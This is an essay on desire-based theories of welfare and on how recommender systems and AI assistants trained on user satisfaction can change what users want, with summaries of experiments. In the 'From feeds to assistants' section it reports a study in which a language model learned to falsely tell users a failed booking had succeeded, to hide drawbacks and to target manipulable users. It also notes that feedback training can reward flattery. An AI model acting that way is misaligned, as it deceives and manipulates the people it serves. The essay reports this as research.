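Heathwood considers a more complete change, which he calls the Brand-New Life. A billionaire offers to move you permanently to a city that doesn't appeal to you, where you would have friends you don't want to know and a career that doesn't interest you. A "complacency pill" would gradually make you want all of this and stop missing your old life, and the new life would satisfy far more of your desires than the old one would have. Heathwood thinks the new life would be better for him, though he wouldn't take it. He doesn't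 consider his refusal irrational, because a theory of what is good for a person does not by itself determine what it is rational to choose. He leaves open what makes the refusal reasonable.

One could instead judge both lives by the desires a person actually has, so that if he stays at home, the new life would have been worse for him. But if he accepts the offer, his actual desires are the ones the pill gave him, and the new life is better. Heathwood also points out that, on this approach, someone who never tries a cuisine he would love is better off for sticking with a dull but familiar meal.

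### Fehige's view that only frustration counts

In *A Pareto Principle for Possible People*, Fehige (1998) argues that, other things being equal, a satisfied preference is no better than no preference, a view he calls antifrustrationism. On this view, a frustrated preference is bad, and satisfying a preference prevents something bad but adds nothing good. Dietz explains this with a comparison from Peter Singer, in which creating a preference is like entering a debt in a ledger and satisfying it is like repaying the debt, which leaves the person no better off than before they borrowed.

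This view gives plausible answers in the cases so far. Painting the tree red does Kate no good, because it only cancels the debt that the pill created. Parfit's addict gains nothing from her injections, and her mild regret makes her slightly worse off. If the improved drug removes even the regret, the view implies that she is still no better off, however proud she becomes. A manufactured preference can therefore never count in favour of whoever created it. Pettigrew's average and Parfit's comparison of strengths don't rule this out.

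But antifrustrationism also implies that a life in which someone gets everything she wants is no better for her than never having been born, and that a single frustrated desire makes it worse. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Antifrustrationism*, a note on open questions, lists eight critiques of the view, and this pessimism is Dietz's main objection. Fehige accepts the implication. The view doesn't immediately imply that people would be better off dead, since most want to go on living and death would frustrate that desire. But a newborn or a carefree teenager may have no desires about later decades, so the view makes it hard to explain what they would lose by dying now.

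Antifrustrationism also treats satisfaction and frustration very differently. If making a man want something he will never get harms him, it seems natural that making him want something he will get would help him. Antifrustrationists have to deny this, and their best evidence is cases like Kate's. But these cases are trivial, and someone who thinks the lamp posts do nothing for Kate may still think a lifelong love of music is a gain.

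### A desire satisfied on nine days in ten

We can now compare the three views by changing Joan's case slightly. Her newspaper carries the crossword, but it fails to arrive on one morning in ten. Count each morning with a crossword as one satisfied desire and each morning without it as one equally strong frustrated desire. Over a hundred mornings, the views give these results, compared with a Joan who never acquired the taste:

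| View | Crossword every morning | Crossword on 90 mornings in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Additive | +100, so better | 90 − 10 = +80, so better |
| Only frustration counts | 0, so no difference | −10, so worse |
| Global, if Joan is glad to have the taste | Better | Better |
| Global, if she would rather not have it | Worse | Worse |

The additive result does not depend much on the numbers. If missing a crossword were twice as bad as getting one is good, Joan would still come out ahead by 90 − 20 = 70, and she would break even only if it were nine times as bad. Doubling the strength of the desire doubles the scores but cannot turn a gain into a loss. Broome's difficulty about scales therefore doesn't affect this case, because Joan's new desire doesn't have to outweigh any old one. The difficulty returns if she gives up something else she wanted to make time for the puzzle.

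Fehige's view gives the strangest result, because it implies that Joan's friend would have harmed her by getting her interested in the crossword even if the paper came on 99 mornings in 100. By the same reasoning, anyone who teaches a child to love football harms him, since his team will sometimes lose. Fehige could answer that new interests often satisfy old desires. If Joan used to want something to do at breakfast and was bored on thirty mornings in a hundred, and the crossword cured this completely, she has traded thirty frustrations for ten. This explains well why hobbies are usually worth having, but it doesn't help if Joan was perfectly content before.

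On the global view, how often the paper comes matters little unless the missed mornings change Joan's opinion of her hobby. But if her friend's enthusiasm made her both want crosswords and feel glad to be a crossword lover, we face the same problem as with the improved drug.

The additive and frustration-only views disagree about whether to give Joan the desire, but once she has it, both imply that someone who finds her a crossword on a morning without a paper benefits her. Dietz thinks any plausible theory must imply this. If someone hypnotises a woman into wanting a copy of *The Song of Roland*, a medieval French poem, then owning the book will benefit her, even if the hypnosis did not. The book will also benefit her if a bystander who cannot prevent the hypnosis orders it for her in advance. So we can't say that desires with a suspicious origin never matter.

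### Arneson's pill and the replacement of desires

Arneson uses the way desires form to argue against desire theories as a whole. If a person's life goes better the more her desires are satisfied, and she can influence what she desires, then she seems to do best by acquiring desires that are easy to satisfy and dropping the difficult ones. This would imply that Elster's fox, who lowered his ambitions without noticing, should have lowered them deliberately.

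An additive theorist can qualify this, because a desire's strength matters as well as how easy it is to satisfy. An ambition of strength 10 with a 70 percent chance of success has an expected score of 7 − 3 = 4, which is higher than the 3 from an easy hobby of strength 3. At a 60 percent chance, the ambition scores only 2, so the hobby is the better choice. If a drug raised the hobby's strength to 10 as well, the hobby would be the better choice unless the ambition was certain to succeed.

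Arneson (2006) imagines such a drug. He is married to Sam, attached to his family and friends, and devoted to philosophy and mountain biking. A pill would remove all these desires at no cost and leave him wanting only casual sex, sectarian sermons, mindless work and television. It would also raise his lifetime satisfaction, so a desire theory seems to imply that he would be better off taking it.

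Readers may recoil from this partly because they look down on television. The essay *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments* therefore changes the pill so that Arneson will happily spend his days reading science. He still leaves Sam, his friends and his work. The essay also stipulates that his life will satisfy him more by every general measure, so his global preferences cannot be the reason the pill is bad. Many people will still feel that something has gone wrong, and their complaint must then be about the loss of his old attachments rather than the quality of the new ones.

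*The Desire Machine* extends Arneson's argument to an extreme case, a machine that makes people want everything that actually happens. Nothing frustrates them any more, and they become lethargic because they never want anything to be different. One possible defence is that a change of desire is rational only if it makes a person's existing desires more coherent. The paper replies that an adult's desires are hardly a coherent extension of those he had at five, though nobody thinks he should have kept his childhood desires. It proposes instead that a satisfied desire adds more to welfare the more *fitting* it is, meaning the more its object deserves to be desired. People who leave the machine want every injustice in the world, and on this view satisfying such desires does them little good.

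This handles the machine well, and probably Arneson's own pill too. But, as the paper acknowledges, it partly abandons the idea that a person's desires settle what is good for him, because something else now determines which objects are worth desiring. It also leaves the case of the scientific pill unclear, since reading science may be as worthy of desire as philosophy and mountain biking.

Another response is that the two sets of desires are too different to compare. The essay on replaceability objects that, if so, we would have no reason to stop someone from slipping Arneson the pill. It quotes his remark that if a friend took such a pill by accident, we should "be neither glad nor sad" for the friend's sake.

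A desire theorist probably does better to say that nobody may count a desire in favour of the act that would create it. Dorsey defends a version of this as a claim about prudence, or what a person has reason to do for his own good. In his example, an athlete can pursue Olympic ambitions with mixed success, or take a pill that makes him want only to be competent at shuffleboard, which is easy. Dorsey says the athlete has reason to promote what he wants independently of taking the pill, so he has no reason to take it. This rule is much like the one Caspar Hare suggested to Harman. It answers both of Arneson's pill examples without ranking hobbies. It also fits the case of the hypnotised woman, because once she wants the book, her desire no longer depends on what anyone does next.

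However, Dorsey accepts that the pill would raise the athlete's overall welfare, and so concedes that it does not harm him. Dietz finds it hard to see how someone could have a prudential reason to choose what is worse for himself. He adds that anyone who calls the shuffleboard life a terrible tragedy, as Dorsey does, surely thinks that the athlete would be worse off in it.

To avoid this, one could build the exclusion into welfare itself, so that a desire counts from everyone's point of view except that of a person deciding whether to create it. Dietz finds that this proposal has very odd results. The hypnotist, deciding whether to make the woman want *The Song of Roland*, must judge that he would do her no good by making her want it and then giving her a copy. The woman cannot stop him, so the desire counts from her point of view, and she should regard the same plan as a benefit. She would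 have reason to hope, for her own sake, that he goes ahead, even though he would have no reason to do it for her sake.

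## Why a system trained on satisfaction may change what its users want

The hypnotist in Dietz's example intends to give a woman a new desire. The way a recommender system chooses what to show can also produce the desires that the system then satisfies, even if nobody who built it intended this.

### How a recommender chooses

A recommender repeatedly predicts how a user would respond to each available item, shows the items with the best predictions, records the user's response, and updates its predictions. The response may be a click, minutes of viewing or a rating, and engineers often treat it as a sign of satisfaction.

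Chee, Weinsberg and colleagues (2024), in *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics*, describe a standard version. The system represents each item by a list of numbers, *v*, and the user by another list, *u*, which it estimates from past behaviour. The item's score is *s* = e^(*v*·*u*), which is higher the better the two lists match, and the system shows the *k* items with the highest scores. If the scores of the items on the screen add up to *S*, the user picks one of them with probability

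*S*/(*S* + *c*),

where a larger constant *c* means that the user is harder to tempt.

Suppose the viewer's starting values, 6 for documentaries and 4 for clips, are the scores, and *c* is 4. He accepts a documentary with probability 6/10 and a clip with probability 4/8. A system that shows one item at a time and maximises the chance of the next click will therefore show him documentaries. If he watches more of them than predicted, the system raises its estimate in the same way whether the old estimate was wrong or his taste has grown.

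### Looking further ahead than the next click

Engineers train some recommenders by reinforcement learning, in which a program adjusts its behaviour to get the most total reward over a series of steps. The number of steps is called the horizon. Suppose the viewer keeps his starting tastes for three months under either feed and then acquires the tastes that the feed produces. Each month's reward is how much he values what he is watching at the time.

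| Horizon | Total from documentaries | Total from clips |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 18 | 12 |
| 6 months | 42 | 39 |
| 9 months | 66 | 66 |
| 12 months | 90 | 93 |

With a six-month horizon, the system does best by showing documentaries. With a twelve-month horizon, it does best by showing clips, because nine good months make up for three poor ones. The procedure does not distinguish between finding programmes that suit the man's tastes and changing his tastes to suit the programmes. The system needs no concept of taste to do this, only records of users who watched more after some months of clips. Its designers may have asked only that viewers be satisfied over a year.

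The program can compute a total despite Broome's difficulty about scales, because it can count minutes or clicks, but a total of minutes does not measure welfare. The total also weights the viewer's starting preferences by the share of the horizon during which he has them, so clips get the higher total when that share is below one third, the same threshold as with Pettigrew's weights. Pettigrew left the weight to the viewer, but here an engineer sets it by choosing a horizon, probably without realising it.

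Systems can also change people by accident. The online post *4. Risks from causing illegitimate value change (performative predictors)* imagines an AI assistant that narrows a man's tastes until he always asks for a burger and fries, because such a person is easy to predict. A commenter replies that most recommenders only look one step ahead, so any narrowing they cause is a side effect, like the changes in people's habits when television arrived. A system that plans over many steps has an incentive to change people, but it might do better by making them less predictable, if their new tastes bring more reward.

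### A model in which the reward function changes

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, gave the problem a general form. They start from the Markov decision process, the usual model in reinforcement learning, which has a single, fixed reward function. Their version, the dynamic reward Markov decision process, has five parts:

- *S*, the possible states of the world outside the person.
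- Θ, the person's possible cognitive states. Each one, *θ*, includes everything that affects how he evaluates things.
- *A*, the actions open to the system.
- *T*(*s*′, *θ*′ | *s*, *θ*, *a*), the probability that action *a* leads from state *s* and cognitive state *θ* to *s*′ and *θ*′.
- *R*<sub>*θ*</sub>(*s*, *a*, *s*′), the reward for that step as a person in cognitive state *θ* would evaluate it.

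The system influences the person through the transition rule *T*, under which the system's action helps determine the person's next *θ*. Carroll and colleagues call a case normatively ambiguous if no policy (a rule for choosing actions) is best by every reward function the person could come to have. The two-feed example is one such case.

The ambiguity remains even if one includes *θ* in the description of the world and uses one reward function for everything, much as Kolm included the causes of preference among the things people rank. Someone must still decide whether that function evaluates a step by the person's present, earlier or later preferences.

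The model does not distinguish a change of taste from learning or a loss of self-control. In the model, a cognitive state includes beliefs and moods as well as tastes, because the methods engineers use to learn rewards cannot reliably separate them.

### Whose evaluation the system maximises

Carroll and colleagues compare possible objectives using an imagined person, Bob. At each step, a system either exposes him to conspiracy theories or does nothing. In his natural state, Bob values exposure at −100 and being left alone at 10. Exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who values exposure at 100 and being left alone at −100. If the system then does nothing, he returns to his natural state.

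The real-time objective evaluates each step by the preferences Bob has at that step, so it maximises the sum of *R*<sub>*θt*</sub>. Over two steps, exposing him scores −100 + 100 = 0 and leaving him alone scores 20. Over three steps, exposing him scores 100 and leaving him alone scores 30. Carroll and colleagues also prove that, in simple cases with one possible, irreversible change of preferences, the real-time objective favours making the change if it allows a higher average reward per step and the horizon is long enough.

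The final-reward objective evaluates every step by the preferences Bob ends up with, *R*<sub>*θH*</sub>. People often judge better in retrospect, but this objective favours exposing Bob even when there is only one step, because it gives his earlier horror no weight and he will look back on the exposure as worth 100.

The initial-reward objective uses *R*<sub>*θ0*</sub>, the preferences Bob starts with, so a system optimizing it leaves him alone if he starts in his natural state. But if he starts as a conspiracy theorist, the system will keep him one, and will bring him back if he drifts away by chance. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Asking him for his preferences again every year may not help, since he will ask for more of the same.

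Starting preferences can also give a system a reason to change someone. In an example adapted from Parfit, Derek's great ambition is to be a poet, though being one would not make him happy. A system that serves this ambition encourages him to become a poet. He then hates the life, but the system keeps encouraging him because it considers only his original ambition.

These objectives roughly resemble common ways of training AI systems. Recommenders trained by reinforcement learning are rewarded for clicks as they happen, which is close to the real-time objective. Developers usually train chatbots on people's comparisons of finished answers, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. This is closer to the final-reward objective because people judge the answers after reading them, and it can reward flattery or hiding information. A developer who learns a person's preferences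 once and then trains a system to serve those preferences over a long period uses something like the initial-reward objective. So ordinary training can reward a system for influencing people or for keeping them as they are.

We can apply all eight objectives in the paper to our viewer, assuming that the service must choose one feed for the whole year.

| Objective | Preferences that count | Feed it selects |
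|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Those he has at each moment | Clips, by 93 to 90 |
| Final | Those he ends the year with | Clips, by 9 to 8 |
| Initial | Those he starts with | Documentaries, by 6 to 4 |
| Myopic | Those he has now, looking one step ahead | Documentaries |
| Privileged | Those the designer considers correct | Depends on the designer |
| Natural shifts | Those he would have had without the system | The default feed |
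| Constrained real-time | Those he has at each moment, if they develop as they would have without the system | The default feed |
| Unambiguous improvement | Every set he could come to have | The default feed |

The myopic objective gives a system no incentive to change users' tastes when the benefit would come only later. But it rewards clickbait, which gets a click now and loses readers' trust afterwards. Carroll and colleagues note that YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid this. Shortening the horizon therefore removes some incentives to influence people and creates others. The privileged objective avoids choosing a horizon, but it requires the designer to know which preferences are correct, and the attempts to identify them by information, endorsement or history did not settle which were correct for the two feeds.

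The last three objectives need a baseline in which the system does nothing. A video service has to show something, so in the table, doing nothing means leaving the default feed in place. The natural-shifts objective gives a system no credit for improving preferences beyond what would have happened anyway, and it still leads Derek to write poetry. The constrained version forbids any change to how preferences develop, which would rule out most good teaching.

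Carroll and colleagues propose the last objective. It permits a policy only if every set of preferences the person could come to have rates it at least as highly as doing nothing. If clips are the default, the objective rules out documentaries, because the man would prefer clips if he came to love them. If documentaries are the default, it rules out clips, because he prefers documentaries now. It would permit a sharper picture, since he wouldn't object to that under any preferences he might develop. But Carroll and colleagues admit that in many cases the objective permits only doing nothing.

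The last example from Carroll and colleagues suggests why no formula has solved the problem. Diana is tired and scrolling on her sofa when an AI personal trainer could nudge her to exercise. She would hate the nudge now, but once she is energetic she will want to be nudged, even when she is tired. Her numbers in the model are the same as Bob's. Many people think the trainer may nudge Diana but the system should leave Bob alone, yet any rule based only on the numbers must treat them alike. The model could include more facts, such as whether the influence involved deception, but someone would have to decide which facts matter, and Hart left that decision open when he called some desires artificially stimulated.

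### Recommendations that raise an appetite for harm

Chee and colleagues avoid that question by deciding in advance which items are harmful. Their recommender never shows a harmful item, but a user who rejects its suggestions and searches on his own may find one.

If a user's tastes are fixed, the recommender does best by showing him whatever he is most likely to click. Suppose he accepts a crime drama 60 percent of the time and a cookery programme 50 percent of the time. When he declines, he finds something himself, and a tenth of what he finds is extremely violent. He then watches something extremely violent on 4 percent of evenings if the service offers crime and 5 percent if it offers cookery. Chee and colleagues prove that, in general, maximising clicks is the best policy when tastes are fixed, even if the designer adds a large penalty for harm.

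The result fails once viewing changes taste. In their model, the user's profile at each step is a weighted average of his inherent profile, his current profile and the item he has just consumed, so consuming an item makes him more likely to choose similar ones. Suppose the system suggests crime dramas, which are harmless in themselves but increase his appetite for violent programmes, which are not. After some months he accepts 70 percent of the suggestions, and 30 percent of what he finds for himself on the other evenings is violent, so he watches something violent on 9 percent of evenings. If the system had suggested cookery programmes instead, he would accept 60 percent of them after some months, but only 5 percent of his own finds would be violent, so he would watch something violent on 2 percent of evenings.

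Chee and colleagues prove that a natural remedy can do arbitrarily badly. The remedy is to choose the best recommendations for the user's present taste, work out how they will change it, and then choose again. Because this method treats his taste as fixed in every round, it chooses the most clickable items and ignores the penalty for harm. Their own method accounts for how each change in the recommendations would alter his eventual taste.

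They tested it in simulations that used real film ratings but assumed how users' tastes would change, with 100 films and 100 users in each genre. They counted a film as harmful if IMDb's parental guide rated it "severe" in any category, such as violence or profanity. For science fiction, the chance of choosing a harmful film was 3.7 percent with their method, 5.5 percent with the step-by-step remedy, and 12.9 percent with random recommendations. Users also accepted more of their method's suggestions. For fantasy, the method did barely better than the step-by-step remedy.

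This approach works if we already know what is bad for people. Unlike the test for harmful recommendations, it would count a violent film as harmful no matter how much the viewer came to prefer it. Clips and documentaries, however, have no parental guide.

### Users who watch more than they want to

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, study a different failure, in which the user's considered preferences never change. They compare a platform to a party host who refills a bowl of crisps after a guest finishes it, when the guest may be hoping that someone will take the bowl away. In their model, an impulsive "system 1" chooses the next item whenever the last one appealed to it, and a forward-looking "system 2" decides only when system 1 is not engaged. They treat system 2's preferences as the person's real ones.

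Suppose a woman opens a video app wanting five videos on average. Each of those is worth 2 to her, and every video she watches takes time that would be worth 1 to her elsewhere. With probability *p*, a video is catchy enough that she starts another without thinking. So once she has had enough, she watches an average of *p*/(1 − *p*) more videos.

| Chance that a video is catchy (*p*) | Videos per session | Net benefit to her |
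|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 14 | −4 |

As the videos get catchier, she watches more of them and benefits less. A platform that takes long sessions as a sign of happy users will think it is improving until *p* passes 5/6 and she deletes the app. The platform in this model is trying to make her happy but misreads her behaviour. Not every catchy item is bad for her, just as a host does no harm by refilling the salad.

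Better information would solve this problem, because the woman wanted about five videos all along and could say so. It would not solve the problem of the two feeds, because Carroll and colleagues find no satisfactory objective even when they assume that the designer knows every preference a person might acquire and how each action would change those preferences. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) continues the work on inconsistent preferences from the user's side. It analyses how far ahead system 2 must look to steer an algorithm that maximises engagement. It also considers letting users press a small, otherwise useless button to signal that they do not want more of something, though the clip lover would have no reason to press it.

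### From feeds to assistants

A chatbot trained on its users' approval has the same incentive as a recommender. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes a small language model trained on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. The model learned to tell users that a booking had succeeded when the booking tool had failed. It also learned to leave out the drawbacks when users were unsure whether to do something harmful, because simulated users who went ahead enjoyed it and gave higher ratings afterwards. Even when only 2 percent of users were easy to manipulate, the model learned to recognise and target them while treating everyone else properly.

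This is good evidence that training can produce such strategies without anyone asking for them, but weaker evidence that it can change what users prefer. A traveller with no ticket is misinformed, and he is worse off by his own unchanged preferences. The advice setting is closer to the viewer's case, but Williams and colleagues wrote the later enjoyment into the simulation and acknowledge that this setup is unrealistic.

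These early models mostly concern what a system gains by changing people. More recent work pays more attention to assistants that stay with a person for years. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue that developers should govern how an assistant affects the development of a user's preferences, rather than treat those preferences as a fixed target. They distinguish passing wants, practical goals, identity and lasting values, any of which may change. Their conditions include that the user endorses the changes on reflection and that the changes do not result from manipulation. This is a stricter standard than satisfying users, but the endorsement condition has the same weakness as in the case of the clip lover.

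Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, worry more about assistants that keep people as they are. They let *V* stand for a user's values, *M* for the assistant's model of them, and *E* for the values that would best fit the user's circumstances. If we leave out random changes and the influence of friends, the next values of *M* and *V* are

*M*′ = (1 − *λ*)*M* + *λV*

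*V*′ = *V* + *α*(*M* − *V*) + *w*(*E* − *V*).

Experience moves the user's values, *V*, towards *E* at rate *w*. The assistant pulls them back with strength *α* towards *M*, its record of his past values, which it updates at rate *λ*. Suppose *V* and *M* both start at 0, and a change in circumstances moves *E* to 10. With *w* at 0.2 and no assistant, *V* reaches about 7.4 after six steps. With an assistant for which *α* is 0.6 and *λ* is 0.1, it reaches only about 3.1. *V* eventually approaches 10 if *E* stays there, but if circumstances keep changing, *V* keeps lagging behind *E*.

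Tomašev and colleagues assume that a user's values are pulled towards the assistant's model of him. *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025) found that the opinions of 266 participants in an experiment barely shifted, while the chatbots moved closer to the participants. Tomašev and colleagues also do not claim that values which fit a person's circumstances are morally better, and someone may have good reason to resist the society around him. Still, their model shows how a user could be content with an assistant that is holding him back. It assumes that people use an assistant more the better it matches their present values, so a user whose values have stayed where the assistant's record put them has no reason to stop using it.

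## What experiments show about systems changing preferences

The users in these models have whatever tastes the modeller gives them. To find out what happens to real people, researchers could run the two-feed example as an experiment. They would randomly assign viewers to a year of clips or a year of documentaries, then remove both feeds and record what each group watched on a television without recommendations, immediately and again some months later. Actual experiments are more modest. Many change something small, such as the number of stars beside a programme, and measure the result at once.

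Such results need careful reading because a recommendation can change what a person chooses without changing his taste. It may give him information, save him the effort of searching, change his habits, or change only what he says when asked. Bowles's test helps distinguish these effects from a changed preference, which should also appear outside the feed that produced it.

### False ratings

Many services show users a prediction of how much they will like an item. Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2011), in *Recommender Systems, Consumer Preferences, and Anchoring Effects*, tested whether this prediction pulls people's own ratings towards it. Psychologists already knew that an arbitrary number can pull an estimate towards itself, which they call anchoring. In one experiment, the spin of a wheel of fortune influenced people's guesses about facts such as how many African countries belonged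 to the United Nations. Those guesses have a right answer, unlike a person's liking for a television show.

In the main experiment, 206 people watched an episode of a sitcom that they had not seen before and rated it from 1 to 5 stars. The researchers told most of them that a recommender system expected them to give it either 4.5 or 1.5 stars. They had made up both numbers. Some participants saw the number before the episode and others saw it afterwards, and the researchers told one group that the system was at an early stage and its prediction was tentative. The average ratings were as follows:

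| How participants saw the prediction | Told 4.5 | Told 1.5 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before watching | 3.48 | 2.78 | 0.70 |
| After watching | 3.43 | 2.88 | 0.55 |
| Before watching, from a "tentative" system | 3.08 | 2.83 | 0.25 |

People who saw no prediction gave the episode 3.22 on average. The prediction had about the same effect on people who saw it only after the episode had ended, so it must have affected how they judged the episode when asked for a rating, not how much they enjoyed watching it. The difference for the tentative system was not statistically significant, so people do not simply move their ratings towards any number they see. They seem to treat the prediction as evidence of how good the show was if they trust its source.

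Another 197 people used a working recommender, which predicted their ratings for shows they had never seen. The researchers displayed some predictions accurately and raised or lowered others by 1.5 stars. Relative to the system's actual predictions, ratings were 0.52 stars higher among people who saw a raised prediction than among people who saw a lowered one. Showing an accurate prediction had no effect compared with showing none. In a further experiment, 61 people rated jokes, and larger alterations to the predictions produced proportionately larger shifts in ratings. The correlation between the alteration and the shift averaged 0.37 but varied widely between people, from −0.27 to 0.87.

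The journal version, *Do recommender systems manipulate consumer preferences?* (2013), concludes that the displayed rating anchors a preference that the consumer constructs. This fits the evidence that people often have no settled preference until someone asks for one. But the participants gave their ratings straight after watching, and we do not know whether those who saw 4.5 would have been keener to watch a second episode. It is safer to say that the false prediction changed what they reported. *Reducing Recommender Systems Biases*, a later paper by the same group, found that graphical displays distort people's ratings less than numbers do, and that the distortion comes partly from showing the prediction on the same scale that people use to answer. This also suggests a change in what people report, because a lasting taste for a sitcom would hardly depend on the scale.

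Naming a price seems to be a stronger commitment than giving a star rating. In *Effects of Online Recommendations on Consumers’ Willingness to Pay*, randomly assigned recommendations changed how much people said they would pay for digital songs. This happened even when people had to listen to a sample immediately before naming a price, so not knowing the song cannot be the whole explanation. The researchers' summary, which Low (2018) reposted on a blog, reports 169 college students and an increase of 12 to 17 percent for each extra star in the first experiment. The Carlson School, the University of Minnesota's business school, gives 10 to 15 percent. The researchers suggest that people start judging whether they should like the song instead of whether they actually like it.

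These results matter for judging welfare even if nobody's taste changed. Suppose a viewer would have given a show 3 stars, but the service predicts 4 and he then gives it 3.2. The service's error now looks like 0.8 instead of 1, and his inflated rating becomes part of the data for its next predictions. If the company used such ratings to check whether users were better off by their own judgment, its own predictions would have made the result look better than it should. The company would also struggle to correct the ratings later. *De-biasing user preference ratings in recommender systems* reports that an algorithm for removing the distortion worked badly, probably because the distortion varies so much between users and items.

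### Different choices from the same tastes

An experiment can rule out a change of taste by fixing what each option is worth to each participant. *Beyond the Stars* (Bohren, Hakimov and Santos-Pinto, 2026) used this approach to study average ratings in an online market. Ratings helped participants choose and raised their earnings when the same products were best for everyone. When different products were best for different types of consumer, ratings left average earnings unchanged but shifted money towards the type that the early ratings happened to favour.

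For example, suppose half the buyers do best with product A and half with product B, and the first few people to leave ratings are mostly those who do best with A. Product A then gets the better average rating, and some people who would have done better with B buy A instead. The ratings have harmed these buyers, because B still suits them best, but an observer might mistake the rise in A's sales for a shift in tastes.

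Recommendations can also work by changing what people believe about a product. *The Informational Role of Online Recommendations* (2022) describes a field experiment on MovieLens, a site that recommends films. Recommending a film made people more likely to watch it, and the effect was larger than greater awareness of the film alone would explain. People apparently took the recommendation as a sign that they would enjoy the film. If they were right, they learned something about how to satisfy tastes they already had.

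The opinions of other users have a similar effect. Zhu, Huberman and Luon (2011), in *To Switch or Not To Switch*, asked people to choose between pairs of items, and then to choose again after learning what others preferred. People reversed 14.1 percent of their choices when they chose again immediately and 22.4 percent when they chose again after a delay, perhaps because they had forgotten their first choice or the reasons for it. They were most likely to switch when a moderate number of people disagreed with them. Whether they chose again immediately or later, they could see others' opinions when they switched, so the experiment shows that those opinions influenced their choices, but not that their new preferences would last.

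### Switching X's algorithm on and off

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment closer to the two-feed example. In the summer of 2023, users of X could choose between a chronological feed, which showed the latest posts from accounts they followed, and an algorithmic feed, which added posts from other accounts and changed the order. The researchers randomly assigned American users to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the final survey. About a quarter of the participants had been using the chronological feed beforehand, so the researchers could measure the effect of switching the algorithm on as well as off.

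Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithm made people's opinions somewhat more conservative. Of those who switched, 25.2 percent called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6 percent of those who stayed on the chronological feed. A combined index of political attitudes moved by 0.12 standard deviations, enough to take someone from the middle of a bell curve to about the 55th percentile. The algorithm did not measurably change which party people supported, how much they disliked the other side, or how satisfied they were with their lives.

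Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect on people who had started with it, and an earlier study of Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 election found the same. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that the algorithm had already had its effect on these people. If so, the results do not show that feed algorithms have no influence on political opinions. People who switched the algorithm on became more likely to follow conservative activists, and a chronological feed still shows posts from those accounts after the algorithm is switched off. By the end of the experiment, the chronological feeds of people who had tried the algorithm contained 60 percent more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had not.

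This is a plausible explanation, but the evidence for it is indirect. People were still on their assigned feeds when they took the final survey, so it could not show what happened to their new opinions once the algorithm was gone. Gauthier and colleagues instead compared two groups who had chosen different feeds before the experiment, and inferred from the difference between them that the effects last. Those who had chosen the chronological feed were slightly older and better educated, and used X more for news. Adjusting for such differences did not remove the asymmetry, but the groups may also have differed in ways that nobody measured, such as how much control they wanted over what they read.

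Even if the effect lasts, it may be because of the accounts a person follows rather than any change in the person. Someone who follows an activist in July still sees that activist's posts in September, so switching off the algorithm removes only part of its influence. When researchers got people to leave Facebook altogether in 2018, political polarisation fell, which suggests that some effects of social media fade when the posts stop.

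It is also unclear whether the experiment changed anyone's preferences about their own life, which are what matter for a welfare judgement. A view about the Trump investigations is at least partly a belief about what happened. The decision to follow an account is closer to the viewer's taste for clips, but the algorithm may have shown people accounts they would have liked all along. The effects on opinion also seemed to come from Republicans and independents rather than Democrats, which looks more like reaching people who were already receptive than changing their views.

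Gauthier and colleagues also cite studies of YouTube and Google's search engine that found little evidence of filter bubbles, in which an algorithm surrounds people with views they already hold. These studies are a reason to doubt the more dramatic accounts of what recommenders do. However, an algorithm can change people without showing them only one point of view. In another experiment on X, researchers used a browser extension to move hostile political posts up or down the feed, and this affected how people felt about the other party.

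### What remained when the payments stopped

*Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) provides the best evidence about what persists. In 2020 the researchers recruited about 2,000 American adults and recorded how long they spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. For three weeks the researchers paid a randomly chosen group $2.50 for each hour its members cut from their use. People in this group used the apps 56 minutes a day less than the others, a reduction of 39 percent. They still used them 19 minutes a day less in the three weeks after the payments stopped, and 12 minutes less in the three weeks after that.

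A payment of this kind changes people's incentives, like the sugar tax that Bowles contrasts with a change of preference. About a fifth of the reduction in app use remained in the last three weeks, after the payments had ended. If the payments had affected only incentives, people should have gone straight back to their old habits. So using the apps less for a while made people want to use them less, or at least made it easier not to.

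The experiment does not show which. In a later policy brief, *Digital addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) note that a habit can also reflect learning or investment. Someone who spent those three weeks reading novels may have become quicker at getting absorbed in one, which Stigler and Becker would describe as a new skill rather than a new taste. The researchers also cannot say how much of the habit an algorithm caused, because they changed how much people used the apps but not what the apps recommended.

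Albert and Hahnel's theorem about markets assumes that people foresee how their choices will change them and act accordingly. The participants foresaw the change but hardly acted on it. They predicted quite accurately how much less they would use the apps after the payments ended. They also knew three weeks in advance that the payments were coming, and someone who took her own habits into account would have started cutting down at once to make the paid weeks easier. The participants' early reduction was only 12 percent of what Allcott and colleagues' model predicts for people who pay full attention to habit.

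The researchers also gave a randomly chosen group an app for setting the time limits described earlier. Of this group, 89 percent used the app, and 78 percent kept binding limits to the end. On average, participants would give up $4.20 to keep the app for three weeks. They wanted help acting on a preference that had not changed. About 42 percent of participants did not want to change how much they used their phones. Some of them may resemble the clip lover, but an experiment with time limits cannot identify them.

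Allcott and colleagues estimate from the two parts of the experiment that people would spend 48 fewer minutes a day on these apps, a 31 percent reduction, if they had no self-control problems. This figure depends on the assumptions of their model, and participants varied widely. The excess was less than 10 minutes a day for 22 percent of them and more than 100 minutes for 13 percent. The sample was not representative of American adults, and the surveys guided people through choosing limits that matched their ideal use, so simply offering such an app would probably have a smaller effect. Short videos have also become much more popular since 2020, so the results may understate how hard today's feeds are to resist.

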